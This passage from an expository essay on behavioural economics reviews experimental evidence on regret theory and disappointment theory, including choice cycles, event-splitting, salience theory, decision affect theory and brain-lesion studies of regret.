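| Likely bet or long shot | 2 × 0.32 × 5.28 = 3.38 | 0.32 × 10.10 = 3.23 |
| Sure sum or likely bet | 3.03 | 0.47 × 5.28 = 2.48 |
| Long shot or sure sum | 0.32 × 10.10 = 3.23 | 3.03 |

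The person takes the first bet each time, which is the cycle that regret theory predicts. Event-splitting can also explain the juxtaposition effect. In the earlier example, the 3,000 prize fills two columns when the winning tickets overlap and one when they don't, so event-splitting makes the 3,000 bet more attractive when they overlap.

In 1993 two of the economists who had run the cycle experiments tested the two explanations separately and concluded that juxtaposition effects came largely from event-splitting. *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects* (Humphrey 1995) confirmed this with a new experiment. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, event-splitting could explain almost all the evidence then available for regret aversion. Their own measurements avoid the problem because every gamble had two different prizes on the same two events.

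The cycles were harder to explain without regret. In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, Starmer and Sugden repeated the original experiments and added versions in which each prize filled the same number of columns in every choice. With the £18, £8 and £4 bets, the predicted cycle appeared in 12.2 per cent of students with the original tables and 11.1 per cent with the new ones. The opposite cycle appeared in 2.2 and 3.3 per cent respectively.

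Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, was not convinced, because different groups of students had seen the original and corrected tables. The groups chose differently even where the two tables showed an identical choice, which suggests that one group was more cautious than the other. That difference could have hidden an effect of event-splitting. But in his own experiment, designed to avoid this problem, he still found significant cycles that event-splitting could not explain.

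Cycles also depend on how easily people can compare the bets ticket by ticket. In 1992 the economist David Harless compared tables that line up the two bets with separate strips that describe each bet on its own, and found that the signs of regret disappeared with the strips. Starmer and Sugden found that cycles became less frequent with strips, and for some bets they no longer favoured the predicted direction. This fits everyday experience, since a person who doesn't notice that her losing ticket would have won the other bet has little to regret. But regret theory's formula contains only prizes and probabilities, which are the same in both displays, so the theory needs a further account of what people notice to explain why the layout matters.

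### Cycles and mistakes

Loomes and colleagues assumed that random mistakes would produce both cycles equally often. This need not be true if many students share the same ranking. Suppose a student ranks the sure sum first, the likely bet second and the long shot last. She finds it hard to choose between the sure sum and the long shot, and picks the long shot by mistake 30 per cent of the time. She makes a mistake in each of the other two choices 5 per cent of the time.

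She shows the predicted cycle if she makes a mistake only in the hard choice, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 27 per cent of the time. The opposite cycle requires mistakes in both easier choices and none in the hard one, which happens 0.2 per cent of the time. Of sixty students like her, about 38 would make no mistakes and so reveal this ranking, and about 16 would show the predicted cycle. In the experiment with these bets, 42 students gave this ranking and 16 showed the predicted cycle.

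A 30 per cent error rate is high, and it was picked here to fit the result, but the experiment cannot rule it out because each student faced each choice only once. In *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) presented the same choices more than once and used the answers that changed to estimate a separate error rate for each choice. Very few people repeated a cycle. Birnbaum and Schmidt concluded that transitive preferences with errors best described their data.

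Some earlier studies found more cycles in the direction that regret theory predicts, and others found more in the opposite direction. Day and Loomes (2010), in *Conflicting violations of transitivity and where they may lead us*, found both patterns among the same people in a single experiment. A regret function that is convex throughout cannot explain both.

### Bets tailored to each person

One possible reason for the weak results is that everyone in an experiment usually sees the same bets, although people differ in their utility and in their sensitivity to regret. A set of bets that makes one person cycle may leave another with a clear ranking. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, dealt with this by measuring each person first. They found each student's series of equal utility steps, measured the shape of her regret function, and built bets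 from her own series. One set looked like this, with three equally likely events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| Bet B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| Bet C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

Bet A is two steps ahead of B on one event and one step behind on each of the other two. The same is true of B against C, and of C against A. With any convex Q, the single large advantage outweighs the two small ones, so the student should prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With the power of 1.5, each net advantage is (2.83 − 2)/3 = 0.28.

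The experiment tested 54 students in Rotterdam and excluded four from the analysis because their answers were confused. Of the other 50, 35 had a convex function, but they hardly ever cycled. Across fourteen sets of bets, the predicted cycle appeared in 4 per cent of cases on average and the opposite cycle in 6 per cent.

Baillon and colleagues checked that their test could have found cycles if regret theory were right. They simulated thousands of people who followed regret theory but made mistakes of various sizes. In every simulation more than 25 per cent of the choice patterns were cycles, and under realistic assumptions about half were. In nearly all simulations, the predicted cycle was far more common than the opposite one.

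The more regret-averse students did not cycle more often either. Among students whose functions were clearly curved, the direction of the curve helped predict the direction of the cycles, but none of these students cycled more than three times.

This is the strongest evidence against regret theory's account of choice. However, Baillon and colleagues measured regret with two-prize gambles and tested it with three-prize gambles, and people may fall back on simple rules when choices become more complicated. The tailored bets also always paid something, whereas most of the bets in the 1991 experiment could pay nothing. But if the theory works only for two-prize gambles or for bets that can pay nothing, it is much less general than its formula implies.

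The evidence supports a convex Q in choices between simple gambles, although distorted probabilities could also explain those choices. Cycles occur with some bets and some ways of displaying them, but they don't follow from a person's measured regret in the way the theory predicts.

### Attention as a rival explanation

Several theories explain the same choices without emotion. Jonathan Leland's *Similarity Judgments in Choice under Uncertainty* (1998) reinterprets regret theory's predictions as the result of similarity judgements, in which people pay little attention to differences that look small and concentrate on those that look large. Loomes later proposed a similar model, in which people compare the two options' payoffs and each option's chance of giving the better payoff. Baillon and colleagues also measured the key parameter of Loomes's model. Students with a higher value made cyclical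 choices in the predicted direction somewhat more often, but the parameter did not predict their individual choices.

Salience theory is the best-known rival. It gives more weight to states in which the payoffs stand out more from each other, commonly measured by dividing the gap between two payoffs by their sum. In Fishburn's example with the die, the first act pays 100 dollars more on five faces and 500 dollars less on a six. The measure is 500/1,500 = 0.33 for the six and at most 100/1,100 = 0.09 for any other face. The two acts are equally good when all faces get equal weight, so extra weight on the six makes a person choose the second act, as regret aversion does.

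In a smooth version of the theory, the net advantage of getting x where the other option pays y is

weight(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y)),

and the person adds these up using the probabilities of the states. This has the same form as Loomes and Sugden's general theory, with Ψ(x, y) equal to the weighted difference. In 2022 the economist Giacomo Lanzani gave axioms for a wider family of preferences that includes both theories. In this family a person gives a score to each pair of payments that the two options might produce together, and chooses by the average score. The correlation between the options matters for that reason, whether the score comes from regret or from attention.

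Experiments that only rearrange prizes cannot show whether regret or salience is at work, so it would help to vary something that affects only one of them. The display changes what people notice while choosing, and cycles become rarer when the display makes the bets harder to compare, which fits an account based on attention. What people will learn after choosing should matter for regret but is not part of the salience formula.

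### Learning what one has missed

People's choices could depend on what they expect to learn afterwards. In a postcode lottery, the winning number is a postcode, so a resident of that postcode who didn't buy a ticket finds out, probably from her neighbours, that she would have won. In an ordinary lottery, she would never know. Someone who fears regret therefore has a stronger reason to buy a ticket in the postcode lottery, even at the same price and odds.

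Zeelenberg and colleagues describe a 1997 bargaining experiment that varied what participants learned about their offers. Each participant offered a share of a sum of money to another player, who was in fact a computer program. If the other player refused, both would get nothing. After the program accepted, participants learned how much less they could have offered. Those told they could have saved 10 guilders reported more regret than those told they could have saved 2, and they offered less to a new partner in the next round.

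The difference in second offers disappeared once the experimenters statistically controlled for reported regret. But a participant who learns that she overpaid by 10 guilders also learns that people may accept low offers, which gives her a reason to offer less next time even if she feels nothing.

Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, came closer to a direct test. They expected regret-averse people to seek risk when the chance of a gain is low and avoid it when the chance is high, as in the long-shot example in the regret section. They also expected this tendency to be stronger when people would learn the result of the option they had turned down. Most participants were regret-averse by the study's measure, but they did not show the risk attitudes the theory predicts. As in Baillon and colleagues' test, the function fitted some choices but failed to predict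 others.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is even less direct. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that regret aversion is consistent with this habit, while prospect theory has trouble explaining it, but regret aversion may still not be the cause.

Some recent work assumes that people feel regret. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (Charalambous, 2025) simulates an epidemic in which people decide each season whether to get a vaccine, and gives them a regret term like Loomes and Sugden's. Moderate regret helped the simulated people correct their mistakes, while too much made their choices unstable. The simulation shows how this form of regret would affect choices, but it isn't evidence that people feel it.

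### Disappointment and certainty

The experiments that count against regret theory fit the idea behind disappointment better. The students Baillon and colleagues tested did not choose as expected utility predicts, even though their choices rarely formed cycles. Prospect theory predicted their choices better than regret theory did, though not perfectly. In prospect theory, the weight of a prize depends on its rank among the same option's prizes. The students' choices therefore seem to depend on comparisons within an option, as disappointment does, rather than between options.

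The students' choices alone still do not show that they expected to feel disappointed, because models that use distorted weights and leave out disappointment can predict the same choices as both Gul's theory and Kőszegi and Rabin's.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2010) found in *Uncertainty Equivalents* that expected utility described choices well when every option was uncertain, but failed near certainty for about 40 per cent of people. Their results were clear evidence against prospect theory's probability weights, and supported disappointment aversion only in an amended form that allows violations of stochastic dominance.

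Gul's theory rules out such violations, so it cannot explain these results without modification. Bell's formula allows them if disappointment is strong enough, as in the example of the woman who would pay to get rid of a free ticket.

The two experiments' results on prospect theory seem to conflict, but the experiments used different gambles. Most of the tailored bets involved no certainty, so weights that describe choices among uncertain options may fail when one option is safe. Andreoni and Sprenger's findings are close to the first reason Allais gave for his choices, that certainty is attractive in itself. People might value certainty because it rules out disappointment, or simply because they like to know what they will get.

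## Whether reported feelings match the terms

Choices alone cannot show that a person likes certainty because it spares her disappointment. A more direct method is to ask people how they feel when a gamble pays out, then check whether their answers follow the formulas and predict their choices.

### Decision affect theory

In *Decision Affect Theory* (1997), Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues showed 67 students at Berkeley one gamble at a time. Each gamble offered some chance of a gain or a loss between $5.40 and $56.70, and otherwise paid nothing. After a spinning pointer settled the result, the student rated it from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated).

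The ratings depended on the amount, how surprising the result was, and what the other possible result had been. Students who won $56.70 gave an average rating of 36 if the chance of winning had been 94 per cent, and 46 if it had been 9 per cent. An unexpected win of $5.40 even felt better than an expected win of $9.70. Students who got nothing were elated if they had escaped a loss of $56.70 and disappointed if they had missed a gain of the same size.

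In the theory, if a gamble can pay a or b and a comes up, the person's pleasure is

u(a) + (1 − s) × g(u(a) − u(b)),

where s is the probability she gave to a. The function g is positive if a is the better result and negative if it is the worse one, and the factor 1 − s makes surprising results count more. If g consists of two straight lines, one for elation and a steeper one for disappointment, this is Bell's disappointment formula with utility in place of money.

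In a second experiment, 47 students rated their feelings about the results of gambles in which both possible results were gains or both were losses, of $8, $16 or $32. Winning $8 instead of $32 was rated 0 and losing $8 instead of $32 was rated 3, so the loss felt slightly better than the win.

Here g turned out to be a step function, adding 29 for the better result and subtracting 41 for the worse, however far apart the two were. The students behaved as if a 20 per cent chance were 33 per cent and an 80 per cent chance were 64 per cent. The rating was 0.71 times the pleasure, plus 0.72. The formula's predictions for gambles between winning and losing $32 use utilities of 32 and −32.

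| Chance of the result | Won $32: formula | Won $32: average rating | Lost $32: formula | Lost $32: average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31 | 32 | −32 | −31 |
| 50% | 34 | 35 | −37 | −34 |
| 20% | 37 | 38 | −42 | −40 |

In both experiments the theory explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in average ratings. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because each fit used 20 adjustable numbers and averages can hide large differences between people.

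The experiments also differ on the shape of disappointment. In the first, g was a power function with exponents of 1.16 for elation and 1.20 for disappointment, so both feelings grew slightly faster than the gap, as in Loomes and Sugden's model. The step in the second experiment is an extreme case of the opposite shape, in which disappointment grows more slowly than the gap. Laciana and Weber's 2008 model requires this opposite shape. Mellers and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to what they missed when they end up with nothing.

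### From pleasure to choice

The students in the second experiment also chose between pairs of the two-result gambles, about three days before or after they rated them. Mellers and colleagues calculated each gamble's expected pleasure, the sum of each result's pleasure multiplied by its subjective probability. They predicted that students would choose the gamble with the higher expected pleasure, and the correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.89. Predicting that students would avoid the gamble with the worst possible feeling gave a correlation of 0.20.

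But expected pleasure is hard to tell apart from expected utility here. If the bonus and the penalty were equal, they would cancel out and the two theories would make the same predictions. With a bonus of 29 and a penalty of 41, all the gambles lose nearly the same amount of utility, about 3 units when the chance of the better result is 20 or 50 per cent and 2.4 units when it is 80 per cent. Once Mellers and colleagues had allowed for expected utility, the correlation between expected pleasure and choice fell to 0.26. Offering a sure sum in each pair would have been a sharper test, because a sure sum carries no risk of disappointment and so loses no utility.

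In 1999 Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov extended the theory to choices between two gambles when people see both results. Levens, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *What might have been*, use the same framework. If the chosen gamble pays x and the rejected one pays y, the regret term is

k × (1 − probability of x × probability of y) × (x − y),

so a missed prize hurts more when the combination of results was unlikely. According to Levens and colleagues, regret usually affects ratings more than disappointment does.

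In regret theory, regret that is proportional to the shortfall never changes a choice. The surprise factor removes that result. Suppose a person can take a sure sum s or a chance p of 100, utility equals money, and she will see how the gamble turns out either way. If she compares the average pleasure of the two options, regret and rejoicing favour the gamble by

2k × p(1−p) × (100 − 2s).

With k = 0.2, she prefers a 10 per cent chance of 100 to a sure 10 by 2.9, and a sure 90 to a 90 per cent chance of 100 by 2.9, although the two options in each pair have equal expected utility. Surprise therefore makes her favour both long shots and sure things, a pattern that regret theory explains with a convex Q.

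These studies fitted a theory to feelings but did not test the models economists had built from choices. Connolly and Butler (2006), in *Regret in economic and psychological theories of choice*, tested those models with 50 students, who played lotteries for real money and said how they expected to feel about each possible result. The answers were reliable, and the feelings depended to some extent on which prizes the two lotteries paid together, as regret theory implies. Otherwise the answers did not fit the models' specific assumptions well. Connolly and Butler thought people's reactions might be closer to feeling generally good or bad than to a mixture of distinct emotions.

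They also found that expected feelings were "modestly predictive" of choices. In the working paper, *Searching for the "Regret" in "Regret Theory"*, Connolly and Butler (2002) had concluded that the feelings did little to help predict which lottery a student would prefer. Either way, reported feelings were a poor substitute for the regret function.

One reason may be that regret involves more than comparing payments. *Regret in Decision Making* (2002) divides it into an evaluation of the outcome and a feeling of self-blame for choosing badly. Loomes and Sugden's R represents only the evaluation.

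### Happiness from one moment to the next

A rating of one result says nothing about how feelings build up. In 2014 the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked people how happy they were every few rounds as they chose between sure sums and gambles. Their model is

happiness = a baseline + w₁ × recent sure payments + w₂ × recent expected values + w₃ × recent surprises.

A surprise is what a gamble paid minus its expected value, and older rounds are given less weight. Recent expectations and surprises explained people's happiness, but their total earnings did not. The same result was also found among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

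Suppose someone takes an even chance of 100 or nothing, with made-up weights of w₂ = 0.4 and w₃ = 0.6. Winning adds 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 50 to her happiness, and losing subtracts 10. The surprises cancel out, so the average is 0.4 × 50 = 20. This corresponds to the case in Loomes and Sugden's model where D is a straight line. Surprises can therefore dominate how a person feels without giving her a reason to prefer one gamble to another.

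How happy people feel may still affect their next choice. *Chasing emotional losses* (Bennett, Fulton and Forbes, 2024) found that people took more risk when they felt worse, while Alempaki's participants took more risk when they felt better. Neither effect fits a utility term attached to a future result, because the feeling comes from past events.

### Patients who do not report regret

If regret guides choices, people who cannot feel it should choose differently. Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004), in *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, compared 18 healthy people with five patients who had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Participants chose between gambles in which they could win or lose 50 or 200 French francs. In some rounds they saw only the result of their chosen gamble, and in others they saw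 both results.

Healthy people who lost 50 felt very bad if the other gamble had won 200, but were indifferent if it had lost more. The patients' ratings did not depend on the other gamble. They still preferred winning to losing, and seemed to feel some disappointment when their own gamble could have paid more. Measurements of sweating agreed with the ratings. Three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes reported normal regret, which suggests that regret depends on a particular region.

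The patients also did worse, losing 110 on average while the healthy people gained 367. In a statistical model of their choices, the healthy people responded to expected value and anticipated regret. The patients responded only to expected value, and gave it about the same weight.

This evidence is weaker than the ratings. Camille and colleagues made the gamble with the higher expected value win less often, so that people would have enough bad results to regret. The patients chose roughly as expected utility theory recommends for small stakes, which was a losing strategy under this design.

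The measure of anticipated regret is also ambiguous. For any two gambles, it is

(best prize of the first − worst prize of the second) − (best prize of the second − worst prize of the first).

Unless every prize of one gamble is better than every prize of the other, this equals the sum of the first gamble's two prizes minus the sum of the second's. For example, if one gamble pays 200 or −50 and the other pays 50 or −50, both calculations give 150. Someone who ignored the odds and compared only the prizes would therefore look the same in this analysis as someone trying to avoid regret.

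Levens and colleagues tested 13 patients with more precisely located brain damage and found the two parts of the earlier result in separate groups. Seven patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the middle of the frontal lobe's underside. They reported regret much as healthy people did, but chose worse. The other six had damage further to the side, in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex. Their reported feelings showed no sensitivity to regret, but they chose better. Levens and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial region links options to anticipated emotions, while the lateral region produces the emotions that follow a choice. The groups are small, but if the pattern is real, feeling regret is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing well.

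Bault, di Pellegrino and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociation between Private and Social Counterfactual Value Signals Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, repeated the original comparison with ten new patients and partly confirmed its findings. Healthy people felt worse about a poor result when they could see that the lottery they had rejected had done better, and the patients did not. But the groups' ratings did not differ significantly across all such rounds taken together, only in those where people had won or lost 5 euros and could have won 20.

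The amount that the rejected lottery paid also had little effect on the ratings of seven patients with damage outside the frontal lobe, although this difference from healthy people disappeared when Bault and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the rejected lottery paid more than the chosen one. They also searched for the exact location of the damage responsible, but no location remained significant after correction for the number tested. In choices, the patients gave anticipated regret about a third of the weight that healthy people gave it, by the same ambiguous measure.

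In some rounds another player had apparently taken the rejected lottery. When that player won more, the patients were as unhappy as everyone else. A formula containing only payments cannot explain why the patients minded somebody else getting the better payment but did not mind missing it themselves, because the gap between the two payments can be the same in both cases.

Brain imaging in healthy people gives some support for treating regret and disappointment as related but distinct. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a review, describes one study in which both emotions activated the same two regions, but regret also produced activity that disappointment did not. In another study, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose with the size of the regret and also rose when people anticipated regret before a choice, as we would expect if people reuse the feeling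 as a forecast. But activity in a region does not measure how much money a person would give up to avoid the feeling, so we cannot use it to set the k in a regret term.

### Feelings now and forecasts of feelings

Recent studies compare people's present feelings about an option with their forecasts of how its results will feel. Grimani, Vlaev and four co-authors (2024) asked 311 American adults to choose between sure sums and gambles with imaginary prizes of 100 to 400 dollars. In a second study, they offered 268 adults real prizes of 10 to 40 dollars. After each choice, participants rated how they felt at that moment about choosing each option, and how they expected to feel if they got each result.

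When the sure sum was larger, people gambled less. In the first study, present feelings about the sure option accounted for about a quarter of this effect, and anticipated feelings about it accounted for about an eighth. Anticipated feelings about winning or losing the gamble, the feelings that regret and disappointment models include, accounted for almost none of the effect of the gamble's prize when the prizes were gains.

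Jaeger, Behrens and Ruesseler (2022) describe a similar pattern in earlier work. How people feel while considering an option, and how they expect to feel after the decision has played out, predict their choice better than how they expect to feel about a single result, such as winning 5 euros. This is a difficulty for the models but does not refute them, because they multiply each feeling by its probability and add the results. When Mellers and colleagues calculated expected pleasure this way, it predicted choices well.

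The order of the questions creates another problem. Grimani and Vlaev's participants rated their feelings after choosing, and someone who has just taken the sure sum may say she feels good about it because she took it. In a 2013 experiment by Schlösser and colleagues, students rated their feelings before choosing between 5 dollars and a coin toss for 10, and their feelings at that moment still predicted their choices. Those ratings could not have been justifications of a finished choice, but they could still reflect a choice the student had already made in her head. To show that the feeling comes before the choice, an experimenter has to change the feeling without changing the prizes or the odds.

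Forecasts of regret also tend to be too high. In 2004 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that subway passengers overestimated how much more they would regret narrowly missing a train than missing it by a wide margin. People are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. A regret term based on such forecasts could therefore predict choices correctly and still be a poor basis for advising people to pay for protection from regret.

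People may also avoid regret less consistently than the models imply. Someone who dreads regret should prefer not to learn what she missed. But *Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people wanted this information even when it hurt.

Bell's theory explains caution by saying that bad feelings are stronger than good ones, and ratings may also fail to settle whether they are. Students who rated gambles for Mellers and colleagues felt disappointment more strongly than elation. Grimani and Vlaev's participants responded more strongly to the size of the loss in a gamble than to the size of the gain, but showed no such difference for sure sums. In a 2016 study by Charpentier and colleagues, people did not expect losses to feel worse than gains of the same size, but gave their feelings about losses more weight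 when they chose. If that is right, some of the caution that Bell attributed to disappointment comes from how people use their feelings in a decision, and ratings of the feelings themselves would not reveal it.
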